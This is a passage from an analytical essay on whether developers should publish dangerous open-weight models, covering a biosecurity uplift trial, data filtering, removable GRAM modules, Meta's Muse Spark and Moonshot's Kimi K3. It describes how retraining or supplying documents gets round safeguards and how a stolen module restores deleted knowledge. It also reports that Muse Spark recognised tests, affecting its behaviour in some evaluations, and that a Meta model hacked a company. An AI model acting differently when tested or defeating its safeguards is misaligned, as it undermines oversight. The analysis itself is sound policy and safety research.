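Other results slightly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of them. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may instead have made success less likely.

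The transcripts suggest why the help was so limited. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, errors a novice couldn't spot. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because these skills are easier to copy than to describe.

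### Why the trial does not settle the matter

The trial turned out to be too small to answer its question, although nobody could have known that in advance. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few people finished in either group that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

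The participants may also have been poor at using the models. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using the same models, so some novices would have done better by copying the model's answer. People can get better results from the same models with practice or a more convenient tool.

Another limit of the trial is the age of its models. Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If so, the open models of December 2026 are roughly level with the closed models of August 2026, which are a year newer than most of the models in the trial. These open models may still be bad at teaching novices to handle cells, but we can't learn that from the trial. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

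In some ways the trial was easier than a real attack. It supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and it let people do the central tasks separately instead of carrying one virus through from start to finish. A real novice would have to acquire the equipment and put the stages together, possibly while hiding from the police. But a real attacker could also take longer than eight weeks and use a model that somebody had retrained for the purpose.

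A developer that relied on screen tests alone would have concluded in 2025 that the best models turned novices into experts. The trial is good evidence that they didn't, and anyone who had wanted to withhold a model because of its scores on written biology questions should take that seriously. But laboratory trials are slow. This one ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February, a delay about as long as open models take to catch up with closed ones. A developer could run a trial on a closed model and use the result to decide whether to release an open model of similar ability, though it would have to allow for the retraining that open weights permit. For most releases, it will have to rely on quick tests and use the occasional trial to judge how much those tests overestimate the help a model gives novices.

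### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

So far the developer has had two choices, to publish the whole model or withhold it. Salvatore Sanfilippo has suggested that developers leave certain branches of science out of the training data, which would give them a third choice if it works.

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested the idea, which originally came from Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a supporter of open models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on either ordinary web text or web text from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

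Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms from a list drawn up from about 24,000 scientific documents, and let through any document with fewer than two of those terms. This cleared more than 91% of the text with little computing. In the second stage, a small trained classifier could check the remaining documents and keep harmless ones, such as an ordinary biology lesson that mentioned pathogens. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had caught, about one in twelve. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

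The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests of knowledge and common sense. As intended, they did much worse on biology questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on some 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted relearning it throughout. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long. This is probably because training a model to refuse only discourages it from using knowledge it still has, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject.

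Ten thousand training steps isn't much of an obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and anyone who can run it can run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be harder to get. The fairly harmless dataset they used for the attack, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make. Dangerous material should be harder to collect, though nobody has measured how much harder.

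Filtering also gave no protection when the dangerous information was supplied to the model. When the researchers gave a filtered model a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, it could answer correctly. An attacker could therefore get around the filtering by connecting the model to a search engine or giving it a textbook. Another technique, which scrambles the way a model processes dangerous topics, prevented this as long as nobody retrained the model. No defence they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents.

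O'Brien and colleagues point out that if an attacker can find the information by searching, they could have read it without the model. That is partly right, but a novice may not understand a virology paper, and language models are good at explaining papers. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether a model that has learned nothing about a subject can search for and explain material on it as well as one that has. Human experts search better than beginners, so there is some reason to hope that the model without that knowledge can't.

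### Whether filtering works on the most capable models

*Deep Ignorance* tested small models that were not competitive with other open models of their size, and it measured their knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions. OpenAI had already tried something similar on a serious product, gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without those cuts.

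OpenAI may have filtered too lightly, because a capable model can still learn a lot from half a dataset. Or filtering may get harder as models get better at working out what they haven't read. Casper and colleagues can't tell which, because developers publish so little about what they removed. From the evidence so far, they think that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a narrow topic, and that filtering does little to prevent general bad behaviour such as abusive language.

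Removing a whole field from the training data would make the open model useless to legitimate researchers in that field, such as a laboratory working on a rare viral disease. Training a second model with the virology left in would solve this, but few developers can afford to train a frontier model twice.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method, called GRAM, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The work comes from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. During training, the virology modules, for example, learn from every virology text, while the rest of the model learns from such texts less often or not at all. Most of the model's knowledge of virology ends up in those modules, which the developer can delete.

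They tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language in an 800-million-parameter model. Deleting a module worked about as well as never having trained on the subject, and the model's other performance stayed close to normal. One training run produced a model that could be set to any of 16 combinations of subjects. In tests that kept virology and removed the other subjects, the method remained about as effective as filtering from 50 million parameters up to 5 billion.

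GRAM also coped better than filtering with careless labelling, which matters because nobody can label the whole internet correctly. When the researchers removed half the labels, GRAM took out much more knowledge of the sensitive subjects than filtering did. The GRAM model predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. The GRAM model still retains some knowledge of the subjects, though some of what helps it predict a virology paper is plain English.

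This appeals to a principled releaser because a threshold no longer has to mean keeping the whole model closed. The developer could publish the model without its virology module and offer vetted laboratories supervised access to the full version. Howard's worry about a few companies holding all the power would then apply only to advanced virology, which many governments already treat as something to restrict.

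Dario Amodei wrote for Anthropic in July that testing should settle whether the risks of open models can be reduced, and he named this research as promising. AE Studio's newsletter reports that Judd Rosenblatt, one of the paper's co-authors, wants the United States to build the world's most capable open model with the dangerous abilities removed before release. AE Studio has an interest in the method's success, and nobody has shown that it works on a model anywhere near that size. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used GRAM in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will.

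The caution is justified, first because Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text, which is quite different from helping a person in a laboratory. They also used only about half a million tokens when they tried to restore the deleted subjects, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Finally, the deleted module is itself dangerous. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module held about 49 million parameters, and putting it back restored the ability. Someone who stole that small file could add it to a legally downloaded copy of the model.

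Deleting a module may also fail to keep larger models below a fixed threshold. As the models grew, the deletion set them back further relative to a complete model of the same size, but Roland and colleagues add in their own summary that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. For example, a developer might refuse to publish any model that scores above 50 on a virology test. Suppose its small model scores 40, or 25 with the module deleted, and its next model scores 80, or 55 with the module deleted. The deletion now lowers the score by 25 points instead of 15, but the developer still can't publish. Filtering could therefore keep a series of models below a threshold for some time and then stop being enough, so each new model would need its own worst-case test, with search tools and retraining included.

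### Whether it could work for hacking

Knowledge of how to handle a particular pathogen comes from a limited number of documents, which developers can remove from the training data. Hacking skill is harder to remove this way, because a model that understands programs well enough to fix a programmer's mistake will usually understand them well enough to exploit it.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training data. Little of what makes a good hacker fits that description. A developer could filter out specialised tricks and tools, but much of the rest is programming, patience and the ability to keep a long plan in order, which companies that sell coding assistants are trying to improve.

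OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss also suggests that leaving hacking texts out of a model's training may barely reduce its hacking ability. Extra training on hacking did almost nothing to improve gpt-oss, because it failed for lack of general competence. The inference isn't certain, since the model's earlier training had already covered a good deal about computers. But it fits the later progress of models, which became much better at general programming and at breaking into networks over the same period.

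The GRAM experiments included a cybersecurity module trained on academic papers about cybersecurity. Deleting it worked, but the test was whether the model could still predict such papers. A model might become bad at that and still be able to find flaws in code. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with useful ones, and Casper and colleagues treat separating offensive from defensive hacking as an unsolved problem.

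The missing knowledge is also easier to supply in hacking than in biology. Manuals, source code and descriptions of old flaws are online, and a model can try an attack on a copy of the software, read the error message and try again within seconds. A novice growing a virus may wait days to find out that the cells have died.

Removing security texts from a model's training data might make things worse for honest users. Programmers who rely on a model to write their software want it to recognise dangerous mistakes, and a model trained without texts about such mistakes would probably make more of them.

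So a developer that could publish nearly all of a model that is dangerous only in biology may be unable to do the same with one that is dangerous at hacking. It could withhold the whole model permanently, which would deprive people of an excellent programming tool, or withhold it for some months while defenders use it to repair the most important software. But a delay only works if other developers with similar models also wait.

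## Two tests of 2026: Meta's Muse Spark and Moonshot's Kimi K3

In spring 2026 Meta kept its new model Muse Spark closed, citing safety, then published the weights of a later version in October. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, planning to publish the weights within eleven days, and carried out that plan. Both companies publish weights by choice, so these decisions are a good test of whether a capability threshold affects what a developer does with a finished model.

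### How Meta came to withhold a model

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his best-known case for openness in July 2024 in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, which introduced Llama 3.1 405B as the first open model to reach the frontier. His safety argument, quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, was that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can keep criminals in check by putting more computing power behind theirs. He also thought that Meta lost little by publishing a model, because the next best models were never far behind.

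Even then Zuckerberg said that Meta might withhold some models. In 2025 he wrote in *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter, that AI beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta had already published a framework in February of that year that ruled out releasing a model with significant uplift towards a catastrophe, so the letter was less of a reversal than it looked.

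Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as a proprietary model, the first from its new Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). *Life After Llama* reports that developers who had built products on Llama were worried anyway.

Three weeks later, Meta explained its safety assessment in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Before safeguards, it rated the model as likely "high" risk for chemical and biological weapons, and "moderate or lower" for hacking. To lower the chemical and biological risk rating, Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, set up systems to detect and deter people who kept making them, and monitored users' behaviour over long periods. A downloaded copy would keep only the refusals,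 and its new owner could remove them. So Muse Spark was acceptable inside Meta's own assistant but would have needed further protection to be acceptable as open weights.

In May, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release because of the results of its safety checks. The ratings Meta published in April support his claim.

The same report also compares Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on what Meta calls bottlenecks, the steps that tend to defeat would-be attackers. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on the chemical bottlenecks, and the best open model scored 53.3. The open model led on the biological ones, 56.3 to 50.0, and they tied at 92 on carrying out an operation. A developer that went by marginal risk could have used these figures to argue for publishing Muse Spark in April, since anyone could already download a model about as helpful. Meta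 still rated its own model high, as a fixed threshold requires.

### The August essay and the October release

Meta released version 1.1 in July, and this time it also let outside developers connect the model to their own software. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the model solved 92.9% of the professional-level hacking puzzles in Cybench at the first attempt, up from 65.4% for the April model. Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for hacking, and it kept the high rating for chemistry and biology. The new version was still far behind the best closed models on realistic attacks. It succeeded in 0.5% of attempts at one set of long scenarios, compared with 26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

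On 10 August Zuckerberg published an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that it appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. His theme is the balance of power. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they ought to lose, but if everybody had one, the courts would become fairer. He thinks the same is true of hacking, because widely available models would help people secure every system. He concludes that withholding capabilities is not the long-term answer.

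He is more tentative about biology. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, and that there are few precedents for judging how likely an attack is. He would control dangerous materials and speed up the approval of new treatments, and he says that if harmful examples start to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". Adjusting after harm appears fits badly with Meta's own framework, under which the company acts on test results before anyone is hurt.

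The essay's most quoted claim is that the most dangerous scenario would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. This doesn't necessarily reject Wang's position in May, because a laboratory that sells access to a model isn't quite keeping it for itself, and Zuckerberg promised only to resume releasing "some" open models. He also promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them.

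On the same day, Meta published the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rated the model's chemical and biological risk moderate or lower. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". Muse Spark 1.2 was then Meta's most advanced model on the market.

Meta took a little over nine weeks to publish the weights, and it announced newer models in the meantime. It released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September and would not say whether it would publish those weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 12 October it announced a stronger series, available only through its own services (Meta, 2026, *Muse Wonder*). Three days later it released Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2.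 The model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Access | Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | Hacking risk before safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Meta's assistant | Likely high | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | Meta's assistant and a service for developers | High | Meta could not rule out high |
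| Muse Spark Open (1.2) | October | Open weights | No rating in the announcement | No rating in the announcement |

### What changed between May and October

The model probably hadn't become less dangerous. Meta's ratings got worse between April and July, and version 1.2 is unlikely to be weaker than 1.1.

Meta's own explanation is better safeguards. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says Meta gave the open version extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks. According to the model card, quoted in Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), the aim was to make the model harder to misuse when it runs without outside filters. There is evidence that Meta had been getting better at this. In one test, 25.2% of attempts to talk the model into breaking the rules worked on the April version, compared with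 0.5% on version 1.1.

But that test used the most convenient attack, arguing with the model. Someone with the weights can retrain the model instead, and O'Brien and colleagues found that this usually undoes such safeguards quickly. According to PyTorch, Meta's release came with support for further training. Most users will want this for harmless reasons, such as adapting the model to their company's code. Retraining a model of this size also takes substantial hardware, which keeps out some attackers, though probably not the small, competent groups that Meta is concerned about in its framework.

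Meta's framework takes this into account. Meta says that before it releases weights, it will test its safeguards against retraining and run its own worst-case test. If version 1.2 was high-risk before safeguards, Meta must have found that the extra training survived such an attack, found that the retrained model still fell short of the threshold, or had some other reason to think the release acceptable.

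One possible reason is that other companies' open models had improved. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open somewhere above Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in general ability but below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. None of those three was available in May. By October, a criminal seeking the most capable open model had better choices than Meta's, so its marginal risk had fallen considerably. This explains a more relaxed view of hacking better than it explains a more relaxed view of biology, because Meta's April comparison had already found an open model about as helpful with biological weapons.

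The business case had also changed. Zuckerberg wrote in August that even a two-month lead over competitors is "incredibly valuable", but by October version 1.2 no longer gave Meta such a lead. Meta had newer models to sell and could afford to give this one away. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta also hoped openness would set it apart from OpenAI and Anthropic and give it an argument for political support. Meta didn't give up all the revenue from the model. According to Lambert, a company that makes more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta to deploy it.

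European law is a less convincing motive. Kitson (2026) points out in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the EU's AI Act spares open-source developers some paperwork. But the exemption covers only truly open-source models that pose no systemic risk, and Meta's licence restricts commercial use and the purposes for which the model may be used.

So almost everything that could have changed did, except that the model stayed dangerous.

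### The report that should settle it

In its framework, Meta promises to update a model's preparedness report promptly when the model's circumstances change, and gives the move from a closed deployment to an open release as an example. An updated report could show which change mattered.

Meta hadn't yet published that report when it released the weights. In the announcement, Meta says that the model met the thresholds for release, refers readers to the model card for detailed results, and promises a full evaluation report "soon". The announcement contains no conclusion specific to chemical, biological or hacking risk, and it doesn't mention whether Meta retrained a copy to be dangerous or how that copy performed. It also doesn't mention the review by the independent directors that Zuckerberg had promised nine weeks earlier.

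Meta's report on the original Muse Spark was also 20 days late, but this was a smaller problem because Meta hosted the model and could still have acted on any mistake a reader found.

In April and July Meta evaluated the model under its "Advanced AI Scaling Framework". In October it said it had used its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The framework may only have been renamed, but anyone comparing the two decisions needs to know whether the threshold changed too.

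### A working threshold or a convenient one

Someone who trusts Meta could point out that the company wrote down its thresholds before it found that its own model had crossed one. It published that finding, although it was awkward for a company known for openness. It opened a small, low-risk model before a large one, spent longer preparing the large one than it had suggested it would, and kept its strongest models closed. If the extra training worked, the threshold served its purpose by delaying a release until the safeguards were ready.

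A sceptic could explain Meta's decisions without a capability threshold, since a company that always sells its best model and gives away the one before would have made the same decisions. Muse Spark was the first product of a very expensive new laboratory, and Meta had good commercial reasons to keep it closed whatever the tests showed. Meta opened version 1.2 just after it had something better to charge for. Wang's remarks in October don't settle the question. Kitson reports that he gave both security and performance as reasons why Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology. Security may well mean danger, but performance sounds more like competition.

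The results of a worst-case test could show which of these accounts is right, though the dates can't. If Meta retrained Muse Spark Open as an attacker would and the copy still couldn't contribute substantially to a biological attack, then the threshold worked, and Meta has found a protective method that other developers of open models badly need. If the copy was dangerous and Meta released the model because GLM-5.3 was already out, then Meta was applying a marginal-risk test while describing a fixed threshold. If Meta never made such a copy, it skipped a step that its framework requires, which would be strong evidence for the sceptic.

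It would also help to run the same tests on the April model with the October safety training added. If that version passed, the safeguards were what had been missing in May; otherwise, something else had changed. Internal company records would be even more useful, especially any showing that safety staff stopped a release the business side wanted. Outsiders rarely see such records, but the independent directors could ask for them.

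On the evidence so far, Meta's decision to withhold is much better supported than its decision to release. Meta backed the decision to withhold with a detailed report, and kept its rating even though an open model was about as capable in biology. To support the release, it offered an assurance and extra training of a kind that attackers have usually been able to undo. My reading would be unfair to Meta if the full report contained a good worst-case result, which a few numbers would be enough to show.

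### Kimi K3 and the fixed release date

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government institutes published their joint assessment of the model's hacking ability.

They used two main tests. ExploitBench has 41 tasks built on real flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, step by step. The last and most serious step is to take over the target by running code of the attacker's choosing. The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the UK institute had also used to compare open and closed models.

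| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks in which the model ran its own code on the target | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | Not stated | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

K3 was therefore the best open model for hacking that the institutes had tested, but it was far behind the best closed ones. It completed one full attack on the simulated network, which four closed models had also managed in earlier tests. CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders and didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms.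 The assessment was also preliminary, and K3's overall score came from ExploitBench alone.

The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for the comparison but didn't have to do so for K3, whose safeguards did not prevent it from building attacks or carrying out offensive operations. Moonshot's hosted service therefore already gave attackers much of the help they could get from the weights, so publishing the weights added less risk than it would have for a well-guarded model. This is a poor defence of the release, since Moonshot was also responsible for the hosted service.

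The release doesn't show that Moonshot has no stopping point, because K3 might have stayed below a reasonable one. Meta's signs of high hacking risk, for example, include an undetected break-in to a company network and a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. K3 didn't produce such an attack in these tests, and the institutes' network couldn't have shown an undetected break-in of that kind. A developer with Meta's hacking threshold might have published K3 on these results, although it would first have had to test a copy trained for hacking. The assessment didn't cover biological weapons.

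Outsiders couldn't learn from the assessment what Moonshot would have done if K3 had taken over the browser in 20 tasks instead of none. The institutes published their findings four days before the deadline for the weights but named no result that would have led Moonshot to wait. Defenders still learned from the test what to expect from the model, but it could have worked as a check on the release only if Moonshot had said beforehand which result would make it delay the weights.

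### How to tell that a developer means it

When a developer withholds a model and cites its dangers, outsiders may suspect a commercial motive. They will be more inclined to believe the developer if it published its threshold for withholding models before it knew how the next one would score. Meta did this, so outsiders could check Wang's statement in May against the published threshold. The threshold has to be specific enough to be broken, though, because a promise to be careful about what to publish is compatible with almost any decision.

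A developer's threshold for withholding a model is more credible when the developer loses something by keeping to it, such as users who switch to a rival or a promised release date. Meta lost some goodwill when it closed Muse Spark, but it kept a model that it could sell access to, so it is unclear whether the company lost or gained overall. A developer that has never taken such a loss may be sincere, but others have less reason to rely on its threshold.

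Evidence matters because a developer can cite danger to excuse any commercial decision. Meta's April report is a good example of what to publish: it gave scores, compared them with those of other models, and included unwelcome findings. For instance, Apollo Research found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognising tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta investigated and found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. Some details of a weapons test have to stay secret, but a developer can show those to a government institute and publish the institute's conclusion.

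Developers that withhold a model need to say in advance how they will decide whether to release it later, so that the decision depends on test results and not on commercial pressure. Safeguards improve, and a model that was too dangerous in May might be safe to publish in October. The procedure would name the tests the model must pass, who judges the results, and how long outsiders have to respond. Meta had most of this in place, including a rule about retraining, a promised report, and a board with the power to review releases, but it published the weights before the report. If it had published a retrained copy's scores two weeks before the weights, a biosecurity researcher could have objected while Meta could still change its mind.

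## How an agreement based on a stopping point would work, and where it fails

A company that keeps to its own threshold holds back only its own model. If Meta withheld a model that could help a novice make a weapon and Moonshot published a similar one a month later, Meta's decision would have delayed the novice by only a month. A longer delay would require several developers to accept the same stopping point and each to expect the others to keep to it.

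### What the developers would have to settle

The companies would need a shared condition, and their existing policies are close enough to start from. METR lists capability thresholds among the elements common to the twelve safety policies it compared. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold covers models that could "significantly help" people with a limited background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's High level for biology also concerns novices, and Meta asks whether a model could contribute substantially to an attack. The wording differs, but the companies are worried about much the same thing. A developer that already has a stopping point can agree to move it a little. This wouldn't work for a developer that would publish a model whatever it can do, because that developer objects to having any condition.

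The developers would also need a test that they all accept, since they could agree on the wording of a stopping point and still disagree about which models had reached it. Anthropic admits that two developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Developers can use the same test for open and closed models if they prepare the models differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, provides for further training before the tests if the company plans to release the weights. A conditional releaser can agree in advance which score will stop a release, then submit a copy trained to be dangerous for testing. An unconditional releaser could test its model and publish the score to help people prepare, but it would release the model whatever the score.

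A competitor shouldn't run the test, because it would learn trade secrets and profit from a bad result. The British and American government institutes have the skill to run it, but a Chinese company may not want to give unreleased weights to an American agency, or an American company to a Chinese one. Institutes in each country could run the same test and exchange only the results, if they trusted each other's work. Testing a model before release can affect whether it is released only if the company is willing to withhold it.

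The agreement then needs a consequence for a model that fails and another for a developer that publishes anyway. If a model fails, the developer withholds the weights until it has removed the dangerous ability or shown that its safeguards survive retraining. An open-weights developer can promise this only if its commitment to release is conditional. Penalizing a developer that publishes anyway is much harder because nobody can take the weights back. The other parties could stop giving the offender early warning of security flaws, and hosting companies could refuse to distribute or run the model. Copies would still circulate, but the offender would lose customers.

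Finally, the agreement needs to include enough of the developers that could reach the threshold while it is in force. The best open models trail the best closed ones by months, so even a one-year agreement on hacking would have to include the leading Chinese laboratories. It would also have to include closed developers, because stolen weights can do the same harm as published ones. Closed developers would agree to guard their weights and give defenders early access. Each open developer that agrees to withhold models past the threshold removes one possible source of the dangerous model, but the agreement effectively stops being useful once a developer that won't accept any condition can release one.

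### An invented example with six developers

Suppose six developers can each train a model above an agreed threshold. In this invented example, every release brings benefits of 10. The first release above the threshold causes harm of 100, and each later one adds harm of 3 because criminals already have most of what they need.

| Decision | Benefit | Added harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish first | 10 | 100 | −90 |
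| Publish after someone else has | 10 | 3 | +7 |

A developer that judges by marginal risk won't be the first to publish a model past the stopping point, because that would do far more harm than good, but it will publish its own once another company has. A developer with a fixed threshold won't publish in either case. The two behave identically until the first release, so their partners in the agreement can't tell from years of good conduct which kind they are dealing with.

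An agreement among six developers to withhold models above a capability threshold would end within months if one carelessly published such a model and the other five judged their own releases by marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to that from models already available, so once one such model is public, the others can justify releasing similar ones.

It may not hold even that long. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that a rival is about to publish. If the rival does, the developer's own release adds only 3 units of harm; if it doesn't, the release adds 100. The expected added harm is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 100, or 7.85, which is less than the benefit of 10. So the developer publishes first, at least if it ignores the harm done before the rival would have acted. The same reasoning favours publishing whenever the developer is more than about 93% sure. Two well-meaning developers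 that hear rumours about each other could therefore break a threshold they both wanted to keep.

A developer with a fixed threshold doesn't change its decision because of rumours that another developer is about to publish. Other developers also have less reason to act on such rumours, which are less likely to be true when more developers are known to have fixed thresholds.

### Does following do any further harm?

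The five followers can fairly reply to anyone who blames them that the harm of 100 had already happened, and that each of them then did more good than harm. The total effect is −90 if nobody follows and −55 if all five do, so on these numbers, refusing to follow just deprives people of a useful model.

One answer is that the estimate of 3 may be too low. A later model may be much cheaper to run than the first, as Inkling-Small was, or easier to adapt. The added harm might then be 30 and the net effect −20. A careful marginal test would catch this, so the objection is to careless estimates rather than to the reasoning. But each follower estimates its own added harm using noisy tests and has a commercial reason to prefer a low figure.

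Another answer is that following this time could make somebody more likely to break a later threshold. If it raises that chance by 8 percentage points and the same figures apply, the expected loss is 8% of 90, or 7.2, which is more than the follower's gain of 7. An effect of that size is easy to imagine, because publishing looks like normal practice once five others have joined the first company, which would otherwise have to defend itself alone.

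But if nobody follows, the company that broke the threshold has the market for such models to itself, which is a large reward. Whether this outweighs the opposing effect probably depends on the type of danger. Few paying customers need a model that is good at making pathogens, so a company that published one would gain little from being alone and would attract a lot of blame. A model that is dangerous at hacking is usually also excellent at programming, and having the only open one would be very valuable. Refusing to follow is therefore easier to defend for biology. For hacking, the other developers would need to penalize the first publisher in some further way, because their restraint would otherwise reward it for breaking the agreement.

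### What developers' policies say about rivals

Closed developers face the same problem with their safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) called the protection of weights a collective-action problem, because one company's precautions are worth much less to society if the others don't take similar ones. Several companies have written this into their policies.

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. If a rival releases a model at one of OpenAI's danger levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

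The last condition was written for rivals that host their models, or at least it works best for them. If a rival has published its weights, anyone can remove the model's safeguards, so OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still be more protective than the rival. The only serious limit would then be OpenAI's judgement about overall risk, which is a marginal-risk test and open to the same risk creep. Even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause, its internal safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models when they decide whether its safeguards are sufficient.

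Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI announced it in April 2025. Coggins (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, compared what the whole policy permits with what it appears to promise, and reached the conclusion in the title. The clause does have one merit, which is that OpenAI must announce any change, so other developers would at least know it had happened.

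The wording of OpenAI's framework may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was coming and that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. A company that pays that much for a safeguard will be tempted to drop it if a rival doesn't use one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still applied the existing framework, under which Astra became the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking.

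Google's clause has fewer conditions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists what the company considers when deciding whether a dangerous model's remaining risk is acceptable, including what other public models can do. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The passage doesn't require Google to announce that it has relied on this, or to remain more careful than the rival. Google may also accept weaker protection for the weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. Together these provisions would let Google act as a follower in the invented example, because once a rival had published a dangerous model, Google could decide that publishing its own would add little risk.

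Anthropic's policy of July 2026 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It fears that if careful companies stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its protections against novices who want known chemical or biological weapons are among the measures it plans to take regardless, so a rival's release shouldn't weaken them.

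For much more powerful models, such as one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff, some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. Anthropic will delay such a model if it is clearly in the lead and can't yet make a strong case that the model is safe. It will also delay if every competitor with a comparable model can make such a case and Anthropic can't. This second commitment rewards competitors' caution by obliging Anthropic to match it, but it no longer applies if even one competitor with a comparable model can't make a strong safety case. Anthropic says it might pause in other circumstances too.

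Companies should state such conditions openly because readers will otherwise assume there are none. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant thought a promise to delay a model "if needed" would be a strange way to say that the company would delay only if other companies did.

These clauses could be less dangerous if the agreement let a company respond to a rival by loosening safeguards but not by publishing weights. The company can tighten a filter again the next week, but it can't undo the release of weights.

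### One optimist is enough

A developer could break the threshold because it is careless or frightened of a rival, but it could also be conscientious and mistaken. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. If several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on their own honest estimate of whether it would do good, the most optimistic of them decides for the whole group. The action will therefore happen more often than it should, and the problem gets worse as the group grows.

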